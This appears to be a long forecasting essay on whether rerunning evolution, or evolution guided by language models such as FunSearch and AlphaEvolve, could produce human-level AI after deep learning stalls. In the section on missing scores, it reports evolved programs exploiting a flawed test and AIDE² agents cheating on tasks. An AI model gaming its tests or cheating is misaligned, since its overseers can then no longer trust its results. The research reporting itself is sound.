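The 10.7-fold rate is the wrong one to use for artificial evolution after a stall, because most of that growth would probably stop or not carry over. The price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.32 a year, according to an Epoch AI figure used in *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*. The total amount of computation grew 3.6-fold a year, so higher spending and longer training runs must account for the remaining factor of about 2.7.

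| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46% |
| Higher spending and longer runs | 2.7 | 42% |
| Cheaper computation | 1.32 | 12% |

If only the last row continued, an order of magnitude that recently took about a year would take more than eight.

The algorithmic gains come from better ways to train neural networks by SGD. Patel and Han found that much of the improvement in pretraining came from better data, but cleaner text wouldn't help evolve creatures in a simulated world. Refinements to network design help only if the search uses similar networks. Some gains would carry over, such as arithmetic with fewer digits and faster ways to run many copies of a network at once. EGGROLL's hundredfold speed-up suggests that evolutionary methods also have easy improvements left to find. But such improvements tend to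 be one-off, and nobody has measured a steady yearly rate of improvement for artificial evolution.

A forecast can also count the same savings twice. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* leaves out algorithmic progress on the grounds that engineers with as much computation as nature used would probably do about as well as nature, partly because of the algorithms they would have by then. The same caution applies to the lower targets for a rerun. A target of 10³⁵ FLOP already assumes a million-fold saving by engineers over natural evolution, so a forecast that starts there shouldn't subtract further progress of the same kind.

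### Dates if spending stays fixed

With fixed spending, the wait depends on two numbers:

years = orders of magnitude still needed × years per order of magnitude

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their largest models. A reasonable starting estimate for the largest training run is 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times as much as GPT-4, but the true figure could be higher. If training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the largest would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and most of the dates below would be five or six years earlier.

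Estimates of how long computation takes to become ten times cheaper vary. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical data on technology, describes one dataset in which performance per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years since 1940. Shulman and Bostrom used 6.7 years in 2012. The more recent growth factor of 1.32 a year gives 8.3 years, as does Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years.

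The slowest estimate comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, or fall tenfold every 13.6 years (Hadshar, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*).

| Computation required (FLOP) | 5 years per order of magnitude | 6.7 years | 8.3 years | 13.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 15 | 20 | 25 | 41 |
| 10³⁵ | 40 | 54 | 66 | 109 |
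| 10⁴¹ | 70 | 94 | 116 | 190 |
| 10⁴⁷ | 100 | 134 | 166 | 272 |

The 10⁴¹ row is Cotra's total for natural evolution. The 10³⁵ row is the low end of the range for a rerun and assumes large savings, while the 10⁴⁷ row is the high end and assumes a computationally demanding simulated world. Reaching 10³⁰ would take savings that nobody has shown to be possible. If intelligence also required a great deal of luck to evolve, a rerun might need another six orders of magnitude of compute, which would add 40 to 50 years at the two middle rates.

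The 8.3-year column is the best guide to the current trend. The five-year column matches the average over the whole history of electronic computing, but progress has slowed. In the dataset that AI Impacts describes, performance per dollar improved by 14.2 orders of magnitude between 1940 and 2014. Getting from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP at fixed cost would require about the same improvement again, starting from chips that already have features a few nanometres wide.

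The superforecasters' rate may be too slow. By 2023 a dollar bought more computation than they had forecast for 2024, and the most expensive training run had already cost more than the $35 million they expected. Their rate fits memory chips better. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that the amount of memory a dollar buys has grown by only about 18% a year since 2010, or tenfold in 14 years. Simulating a planet would require keeping track of a very large number of creatures and objects, so memory might limit the simulation before computation did.

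If deep learning stalled later, the wait after the stall would be shorter, because spending on deep learning would have funded larger computers in the meantime. If training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year until 2030, the largest would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would then take 80 or 100 years from the stall at the two middle rates, instead of 94 or 116.

The table gives the cost of one successful run, but researchers would need to experiment first. Cotra estimated that AI projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final training run, and she expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs got more expensive. If a rerun of evolution cost ten times as much as its final run, it would become affordable seven or eight years later. The delay could easily be longer, because nobody knows which simulated worlds would work.

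### Other published dates

Shulman and Bostrom compared the speed needed to rerun evolution in one year, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, with the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of the fastest computer in 2012. They concluded that "even a century of continued Moore's law would not be enough". Moore's law is the observation that transistor counts on chips double about every two years, though people often use the term loosely for the falling price of computation. At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, a century gives 15 orders of magnitude, which only just reaches the bottom of their range. With the low end corrected to 10³⁴ FLOP/s, the wait from 2012 would be 121 years, until about 2133. Reaching the top of the range would take until 2200.

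Shulman and Bostrom's estimate was for a simulation of evolution with no shortcuts. They left open when a more efficient rerun would be feasible, and thought it might have to use as many as thirty orders of magnitude less computation to be feasible soon. Other writers have repeated the estimate as a forecast. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, for example, says that matching evolution would take more than a century of Moore's law.

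In his discussion with Sempere, Kokotajlo wrote that there would "maybe" be enough computation to repeat evolution in 2090 or so, which matches Cotra's curve for the evolution anchor. That is half a century earlier than the date in the 8.3-year column because Cotra's model adds five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress and lets spending rise to more than a trillion dollars.

Kokotajlo cautioned that the date matters only if no other route to human-level AI makes progress before then. He added that even with enough computation, the run itself might take dozens of years, because signals take time to travel between machines. He used the evolution anchor as a loose upper limit, and objected to treating it as a likely requirement and then extending Moore's law towards it across many decades.

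*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* calls it "somewhat likely" that developers could match evolution's computation this century if the price of computation keeps falling at its current pace. Its projection considers only hardware and allows spending of up to $100 billion on a single run. With economic growth included, it projects that the computation a given share of the economy can buy will grow 1.35-fold a year. A $100 billion run in 2100 would then provide about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, which is enough for many abbreviated versions of evolution but only about 1/400 of Cotra's total. The same trend would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2120.

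Its targets are also easier to picture than Cotra's worms. One is to simulate 100,000 generations of a million individuals, each with a human-sized brain. That is 10¹¹ lives, roughly the number of people who have ever lived. At 10²⁴ FLOP per life, the total is 10³⁵ FLOP. The published range for this scenario is 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ FLOP, so this simple calculation matches the low end.

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to this way of forecasting because, in Alexander's summary, Cotra's model depends almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If it does, computers eventually become powerful enough for almost any method, even a very wasteful one. If the limit on how far computing prices can fall is made seven orders of magnitude tighter, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 drops from 78% to 34%. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions,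 such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. He also thinks AI is on course to become transformative before Moore's law ends, in which case the assumption hardly matters.

This reply works for Cotra's overall forecast, which depends mostly on anchors that need far less computation, but not for a rerun of evolution. Cotra also published a conservative version of her model, in which the price of computation halves every 3.5 years and falls by only four orders of magnitude. Its combined probability for 2100 was still 50%, and only the evolution anchor came out lower. After a stall, with spending fixed, only the falling price of computation would bring a rerun closer, and nostalgebraist's charge would be almost literally true.

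### Could chips get that cheap?

Energy limits how long prices can keep falling. Today's AI chips perform roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules. The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, including all its oil, gas and coal, so the run would use as much energy as the world does in 170 million years. Collecting that much energy from all the sunlight that Earth absorbs would take 25,000 years.

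Chips will become more efficient, but only up to a limit. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum energy efficiency of the current type of silicon chip, given the energy lost in switching transistors, moving signals along wires and leaking current. Their central estimate was about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, at only four bits of precision.

| Computation required (FLOP) | World energy use at 10¹² FLOP per joule | World energy use at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule |
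|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 15 hours | 10 seconds |
| 10³⁵ | 170 years | 12 days |
| 10⁴¹ | 170 million years | 33,000 years |
| 10⁴⁷ | 170 trillion years | 33 billion years |

Even the best silicon chips therefore could not repeat evolution at Cotra's full total. If a rerun needed only 10³⁵ FLOP, the same improvement would turn it from an impossible project into one that a large country could power.

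The efficiency limit also puts a floor under the price. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10⁷ joules of electricity. With the best possible silicon chips, that would be enough for

7.2 × 10⁷ joules × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

even if the chips themselves were free. This is about twice the 2 × 10²³ FLOP per dollar at which Cotra's price limit takes effect. She called her hardware prices the forecasts "most likely to be knowably mistaken", as Hadshar reports, and trusted them only until about 2040. Her limit nevertheless looks about right for silicon.

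At this price, the electricity for 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost nearly $300 quadrillion, more than 2,000 times annual world GDP. The electricity for 10³⁵ FLOP would cost a little under $300 billion, which is close to 1% of current US GDP and similar to the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money.

Several entries in the table of dates are therefore unrealistic. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2023, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost roughly $1 billion. With that budget, the largest possible run on silicon would be about 4 × 10³² FLOP. At the two middle rates, prices would fall far enough to allow this after 37 to 46 years, and then stop falling. A project could reach 10³⁵ FLOP at about the same time by spending several hundred times as much, but no plausible budget would be enough for 10⁴¹.

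Going further would require a different kind of computer. Cotra expected some of the long-term gains in her forecast to come from new technologies, such as optical, three-dimensional, quantum and reversible computing. Landauer's limit would still set a minimum energy for every bit a computer erases. If a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, a room-temperature machine operating at this limit would need as much energy as the world uses in 50 to 500 years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. A reversible computer avoids most erasures, so it could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that can compete with ordinary chips.

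### What a stall would do to spending

The table of dates assumes that spending would hold steady after a stall, but it could easily fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* shows that spending on training has grown much faster than chips have improved. Companies have kept spending more because larger models have kept getting better, and a stall would remove that reason.

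AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, even though the technology showed no sign of a stall. Evidence of a stall would probably cause a much larger fall.

Borrowing would make it worse, because if a stall wiped out the expected profits, lenders could lose money on existing data centres and refuse to fund new ones. The Bank of England has warned that the growing use of debt to pay for AI adds to risks in the financial system.

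At the two middle rates, a 90% cut in spending would delay every date in the table by seven or eight years. The cut could add a longer delay indirectly, by slowing the fall in chip prices. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* suggests that rising investment may have caused part of the fall in the price of computation. Manufacturers build the very expensive factories that new generations of chips require because they expect to sell the chips. If demand for AI chips collapsed, the fall in prices might slow to about the superforecasters' rate, and 10³⁵ FLOP would take 109 years to become affordable instead of 66.

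A crash could also help a brute-force project, because the data centres would still exist and their owners might rent them out for little more than the cost of electricity, at least until the chips wore out. Today's models would still be useful, and income from them could keep much of the industry going. But the cheap capacity would be a one-time gain. Shulman and Bostrom thought that more hardware, specialised chips and longer runs could together contribute only a few orders of magnitude.

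Spending could rise if a government or a very rich company decided that a rerun was worth a megaproject. Raising the budget from $1 billion to 1% of US GDP would bring the dates forward by 15 to 20 years. Cotra allowed for that much spending because transformative AI would look achievable and enormously valuable by then. After a stall, however, the best-funded method in the field's history would have just failed, and sponsors of a rerun would have to believe in a method with a much weaker record.

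Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions an economic model in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today. Epoch AI considers this dubious, and observes that uncertainty about returns prevents anything like it in practice. A rerun of evolution would be harder to justify to investors than a larger language model. A company can sell each language model while it develops the next, but the early stages of a rerun would produce only the equivalent of worms and fish. Without products, a rerun might have to rely on public money, as particle physics does. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion to build, and a budget of that size would bring the dates forward by only five or six years. Investors would be more willing to fund an evolutionary search that started from existing AI models, because it could produce something useful within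 months.

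## How much faster is evolution when existing AI models guide it?

If deep learning stalled, existing language models could still guide an evolutionary search by reading the best programs found so far and suggesting changes, so the search would not have to rely on random mutation. In the best direct comparison, a search guided this way solved a mathematical problem after about two million trials, while random mutation had not solved it after more than 50 million. But the method needs a quick and reliable way to score candidate programs, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

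### Why informed changes need fewer trials

Many improvements to a program require several edits that are useless separately. Renaming a variable, for example, breaks a program unless every line that uses the variable changes too. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues tested how often a single mutation could fix every bug in a program. They took a short program that reports whether the sum of four bits is odd and added up to five bugs, of which the first four were misnamed variables and the fifth was a changed number.

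Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew, and it never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 trials. A small language model trained on programmers' changes to real code could still fix all five.

The advantage of informed edits over random ones grows quickly with the number of bugs that must be fixed together, because the chances multiply. Suppose a random edit repairs a given bug one time in 20, and an informed edit one time in two. With one bug, informed edits need a tenth as many trials. With five, random edits succeed once in 3.2 million trials and informed edits once in 32, which is 100,000 times as often. This partly answers Yampolskiy's point that simple programs rarely become complex through small changes that each leave them working, since a language model can make a large change without breaking the program.

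### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The best-known early system of this kind is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write a test that scores solutions and a simple starting program.
2. The computer picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model in order of score.
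3. The model writes a new program that continues the series.
4. The computer runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The process repeats from step 2, with several separate populations. From time to time, the computer deletes the worst half of the populations and restarts them with copies of the best survivors.

One of the problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions along each axis, such that no three of the points lie on a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that gave each point a priority, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

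The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) compares FunSearch, the guided search, with random mutation. Both searched for a collection of 3,003 vectors that mathematicians can use to build large cap sets. FunSearch found the full collection in two of five runs, after about two million programs. Random mutation always fell at least 240 vectors short, and it had stopped improving. The researchers had even tuned the random mutations with some of FunSearch's best programs in mind.

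Dividing 50 million by two million suggests that guidance cut the number of programs needed by a factor of at least 25. If the three failed runs count, the guided search needed about six million programs per success, which lowers the minimum factor to about eight. The true factor could be far larger, because random mutation might never have succeeded.

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole files of hundreds of lines. It also uses stronger models and gives them more information about the problem and earlier attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of proposals are enough, where FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve also does better with better models, whereas larger models hadn't helped FunSearch. If deep learning stalled later, researchers would therefore have a better model to guide evolution.

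AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a faster way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method that took fewer and also extended to larger matrices of ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, using complex numbers. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

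Google also uses a rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres. Another result made part of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These gains are valuable at Google's scale, but rerunning evolution would take orders of magnitude more computing power than today's computers provide.

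### Does the evolution matter, or only the model?

AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues removed the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time. This shows that building on earlier attempts helps, but not that the search needs a large population, as natural evolution did.

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 40 programming-contest problems, using the same model and 600,000 tokens (about four dollars) per problem. They adapted ShinkaEvolve, a newer system that keeps an archive of programs, and wrote their own system, FlashEvolve.

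| Method | How it uses the model | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Writes separate programs and never revises them | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Evolves programs from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent refinement | Revises one program several times, then starts again | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Revises the best program so far, with occasional restarts | 41 | 1,542 |

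The difference between the last two methods is too small to be meaningful, but both clearly beat ShinkaEvolve. Programs from the archive took up almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, leaving fewer tokens for new attempts. Each new program also improved less on the one before it.

Revision seems to work partly because of detailed feedback. When the prompt included error messages and results for each test case, the model fully repaired a partly failing program on its next attempt 52% of the time, compared with 36% without them. Ordinary selection uses only the candidates' scores, whereas a language model can base its next change on the details of a failure. But the experiment's final scores did not clearly differ with and without the detailed feedback, so it may matter less over a long search.

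Much of the benefit of guided evolution appears to come from a capable model revising its own work, though keeping a population of candidates may be more useful in longer searches or on problems with many dead ends. If deep learning stalled because models couldn't do some kind of task, they might also be poor guides for a search aimed at that task.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers have also used this kind of search to improve AI agents, systems that use a language model and other software to carry out tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started with a simple programming agent and had it rewrite its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of working agents and tends to choose parents that score well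 and have few offspring.

After 80 rewrites, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to an agent didn't help it make further changes, and progress soon tapered off. The second had no archive. Every new agent was built from the latest working version, even if that version had got worse. This control also did worse than the full system, but it doesn't show that a large archive is necessary, because keeping only the best agent would also have avoided building on bad changes.

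The language model never changed, so all the gains came from the surrounding software. Some of them carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems in the best agent, compared with 19% in the original agent.

The strongest successor is Weco AI's AIDE². In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one AI agent to rewrite another that improves code for AI research and similar work. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent scored better on hidden tests. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

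The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. But comparing eight days with two years is unfair, because AIDE² started from a simplified human design and used the company's best agent to propose the rewrites.

If self-improvement compounded, the improved agents should also have been better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues used one of them to improve agents, and it did produce further gains, but they couldn't tell whether it did this better than the human-designed agent. The results therefore show that guided search can make agents better at research, but not that the process speeds up.

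### What a saving per improvement does to the total

For a search that makes one improvement after another, the total computation is roughly

total = improvements × trials per improvement × (FLOP per proposal + FLOP per test)

Suppose a search needs 1,000 improvements, random mutation takes a million trials to find each one, and every test takes 10¹⁸ FLOP. Generating mutations takes almost no computation, so the total is 10²⁷ FLOP. Now suppose a language model needs only 1,000 trials per improvement and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP for each proposal, about as much as a model with 100 billion weights uses to write 5,000 tokens. The total falls to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

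If finding each improvement takes a thousandth of the computation, the whole search also takes a thousandth, because its total is the sum of the computation for each improvement. The reductions multiply only when several changes have to happen at once, as in the experiment with five bugs.

The saving disappears if each test takes very little computation. With tests of 10¹² FLOP, random mutation would need 10²¹ FLOP in total, and the guided search would need about the same because running the model also takes computation. In AIDE², the tests took far more computation than the proposals, so it was worth using a strong model for the proposals. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time on a single test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that when every test has a fixed time limit, total testing time grows in proportion to the number of calls to the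 model.

A few improvements that the model can't help with would limit the saving severely. With tests of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the totals would be as follows:

| Improvements the model helps with | Total (FLOP) | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 1,000-fold |
| 990 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 91-fold |
| 900 | 10²⁶ | 10-fold |

If a language model made most of the search easy but couldn't help find the few ideas that deep learning lacked, searching for those ideas would take nearly all the computation.

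Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for natural evolution counts the nerve activity of animals such as worms, rather than the number of trials. A language model that suggests better changes to a program doesn't reduce the number of animals, so a thousandfold saving can't simply be applied to her estimate. Doing so would reduce it to 10³⁸ FLOP and bring a rerun about 25 years closer, if computation keeps getting ten times cheaper every 8.3 years. Nobody has measured the saving on brains or simulated animals, and it varies greatly even among programming problems. Applying it to the lower target of 10³⁵ FLOP could also count some shortcuts twice.

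The genome anchor fits the calculation better because Cotra based it on a number of trials. With a thousandth as many trials, its total would fall from about 10³³ to 10³⁰ FLOP. At fixed spending, that would become affordable after about 25 years instead of 50. This is only an illustration, since no experiment has tested a language model's suggestions on trials that each simulate five years of learning.

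### The missing score

All these systems work only if a computer can measure which candidates are better. A computer can count the points in a cap set or the multiplications in an algorithm, but it can't easily measure whether an AI system would be a good manager, or whether its two-year research programme was worthwhile. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that problems that require manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

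An imperfect score can be worse than a slow one, because the search will favor programs that exploit its flaws. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one of them, and it scored more than four times any earlier result because the test didn't check that all 100 were included. Only 2 of the 40 runs with that method found this flaw, so a smaller experiment could easily have missed it. A brute-force search would run far more trials and would be more likely to find such flaws.

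Scores can mislead even without an obvious trick. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored contest programs on hidden test cases. On one problem, a program that had improved on the public cases lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones, while a program from a different system gained 1,606.

Hidden tests help reduce cheating. AIDE² selected agents by their scores on hidden tests, and its agents' rate of cheating on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%. But researchers still have to decide what the hidden tests should measure. They could ask a language model to grade work that has no automatic test, though a model that can't do a task well may also be bad at judging it.

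Natural selection produced intelligence without a score for it, because animals had to survive in a world where intelligence was sometimes useful. Engineers could imitate this by judging AI systems on their success in real work, such as running a business, but the results would be slow to arrive and noisy. If each candidate had to run a business for a year, 100 successive improvements would take a century, no matter how many candidates were tested at once.

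Scoring how well a system learns is more promising. If poor sample efficiency had caused the stall, researchers could search for a learning algorithm that did more with a fixed amount of data. Sample efficiency is much easier to measure than general intelligence. Vakde's training run on ARC puzzles cost 67 cents, so testing 10,000 variations of it would cost under $7,000. However, an algorithm that performs best on small puzzles may not work on large networks or messy tasks, and larger tests cost more. Still, this approach answers much of the objection for one of the most likely causes of a stall.

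### New results from familiar ideas

Language models may also keep suggesting variations on designs from their training data. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row, without selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation in the same programming language did not get stuck in this way. Selection and prompts that ask for a different approach might help, but the result suggests that a search guided by a language model could miss designs that random mutation would eventually reach.

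Real searches show some of the same behaviour. Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs with four systems and found that the most common edit was to adjust a number. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. The final programs were typically only four to six edits away from the starting program.

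These habits haven't prevented new results in mathematics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on AlphaEvolve to improve bounds on how many ones a table of zeros and ones can hold without forming certain patterns. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. Its system called a language model once per round and kept no population of programs.

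Such results are new, but many are small refinements. In one packing problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 2.6340 to 2.6358. The 48-multiplication method is more impressive because mathematicians had searched for one for decades. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is stronger evidence that AI can go beyond minor variations, at least where a computer can check the proof.

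The evidence on learning algorithms is more mixed, and it matters more after a stall, when progress might require a fundamentally new method. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and uses the results to guide an evolutionary search. The system found better settings and some improvements to training algorithms, but no fundamentally new methods. AutoML-Zero found gradient descent without using a language model, but it is still unclear whether a search can find a learning method that people don't already know.

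### Would success count as brute force?

Guided evolution is better described as automated research than as brute force, because it relies heavily on what language models learned from human writing through SGD. A search that takes a few thousand informed trials is very different from one that simulates 10³¹ worm lives. Guided evolution could become closer to brute force, however, if the hardest steps still took billions of trials.

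A successful search guided by existing models could show that deep learning had not stalled, depending on what it found. If it found a better way to train neural networks by SGD, deep learning would start improving again, and the stall would have been temporary. If it found a learning algorithm that replaced SGD, evolution would have succeeded after a real stall, even though SGD had trained the models guiding the search. Better software around existing models is harder to classify. The intelligence would still come mostly from deep learning, but the improvement would not have come from further training, so it seems reasonable to count this as progress after a stall too.

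The distinction affects the forecast because companies already use guided search to improve AI. In 2025, for example, AlphaEvolve was speeding up Gemini's training. If such searches can readily find whatever deep learning lacks, they will probably prevent a stall or end it quickly. A stall that lasted for years would mean these searches had been running all that time without finding it. Someone optimistic about guided evolution should therefore think a lasting stall less likely, but should expect guided evolution to take longer to succeed if one happens anyway.

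## Would another route reach human-level AI first?

If deep learning stalls, people might invent a new method to replace it, or copy a human brain onto a computer neuron by neuron. Both routes have decades to succeed before evolution could, because even a heavily shortened rerun of evolution would probably not be affordable until the 2060s or 2070s. Simple rules based on the history of AI suggest about even odds that a new method will arrive within 15 to 25 years. The most detailed forecast for copying a human brain puts it in the late 2040s, but its author says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

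### How long do new methods take to arrive?

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander applies it to AI research in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was then nine years old, so he expects an advance of similar importance in about nine more. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which suggests a wait of 16 years for an advance as important as deep learning.

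These numbers follow from assuming that we are at a random moment in the gap between two advances. Suppose the last advance came a years ago and the next is T years away. The share of the gap that has already passed, a/(a + T), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if that share is at least a/(a + t), so

chance of a successor within t years = 1 − a/(t + a) = t/(t + a)

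With a = 9, the chance is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% (9/18) within nine. With a = 16, it reaches 25% in a little over five years and 50% in 16. Alexander concludes that even someone who is sure current methods will fail should see a 25% chance of a replacement within three to five years.

For a stall in deep learning, 16 years is the more relevant number. If a new architecture replaced the transformer but still learned by SGD, deep learning would have recovered. LeCun expects a replacement of roughly this kind, while Marcus thinks human-level AI will combine deep learning with something else. The wait also depends on when the stall happens. If deep learning stalled in 2031, a would be 21, and the formula would give a 25% chance within seven years and a 50% chance within 21.

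The formula is hard to test against history because its 50% forecasts come out right almost automatically. In any gap that eventually ended, the remaining wait was shorter than the time already passed for exactly half of the gap, so forecasts spread evenly across it would be right half the time. One of the gaps on Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. Someone using the formula in 1983 would have given even odds of the next advance by 1999 and a 63% chance by 2010, so the formula would not have been far off even for this 43-year gap.

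The assumption that the question is asked at a random moment could fail. After a stall, people would be asking it because deep learning had stopped improving. A successor might then be closer, since more researchers would be looking for one, or the stall might show that the remaining problem is unusually hard.

Another approach is to assume that big advances arrive at a constant average rate. Alexander's list has three that are arguably as basic as deep learning: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning itself. That is about one every 25 years, which gives

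chance of a successor within t years = 1 − e^(−t/25)

| Rule | Years until 25% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, for an advance like the transformer | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| Lindy's law, for an advance like deep learning | 5 | 16 | 144 |
| Constant rate, one advance every 25 years | 7 | 17 | 58 |

The medians in the last two rows are nearly the same, although three events are very little data. The rows differ most in the probability of long waits, which is much higher under Lindy's law than at a constant rate. Both estimates assume that one advance would be enough. If human-level AI needed two advances, one after the other, the median wait at the constant rate would be 42 years.

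Alexander considers the objection that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take longer. He replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about the same. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems can increasingly do research themselves, so he treats the formula as an upper limit on the wait. A stall would weaken this reply, because funding and jobs might shrink. But existing AI systems would still be available to help with research, including the kind of guided search that Google already uses.

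He also expects any interruption to be short. If larger models stopped improving, he thinks companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would resume from where it had stopped. In a stall lasting several years, the obvious alternatives would have failed too, and the remaining wait would probably be longer than the formula suggests.

Jennifer Lin is much less optimistic. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thinks needing a new paradigm could add far more than 30 years. Lindy's law with a = 16 gives a 35% chance that the wait exceeds 30 years, so her view is less extreme than it sounds.

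### What happened in the AI winters

AI has had two long slumps in funding and interest, called AI winters. Historians usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 to 1993. If a stall caused a third winter of similar length, it would delay a new method by six or seven years.

But funding recovered long before researchers solved the technical problems. The first winter ended with a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These turned out not to lead to human-level AI. Neural networks took much longer to recover. Many researchers abandoned them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on their limitations in 1969. Interest revived in 1986, when a paper popularised backpropagation, but neural networks came to dominate AI only after 2012.

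Some of the ideas behind that success date from the second winter or soon after. LeCun was training convolutional networks, which are good at recognising images, in 1989. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network with a longer memory, in 1997. Both designs became far more useful once computers were fast enough to train large versions on large datasets. So a method that could replace deep learning may already exist in a little-read paper, and may need more computing power to become useful.

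### Do new ideas or faster computers set the pace?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks biological estimates like Cotra's are useless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because the amount of computation a task takes depends on the method, and the first method to succeed may be one nobody has thought of. In 1988, Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, based on when computers would match the brain's processing power. In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec had no way of knowing what that much computation would achieve, and Cotra has the same problem. Yudkowsky also mentions Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did with its median of 2050.

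An unforeseen idea could make human-level AI arrive earlier or later. In their table of criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt put both Yudkowsky and Lin under "paradigm shift", but list Yudkowsky's objection as a reason to expect human-level AI much sooner.

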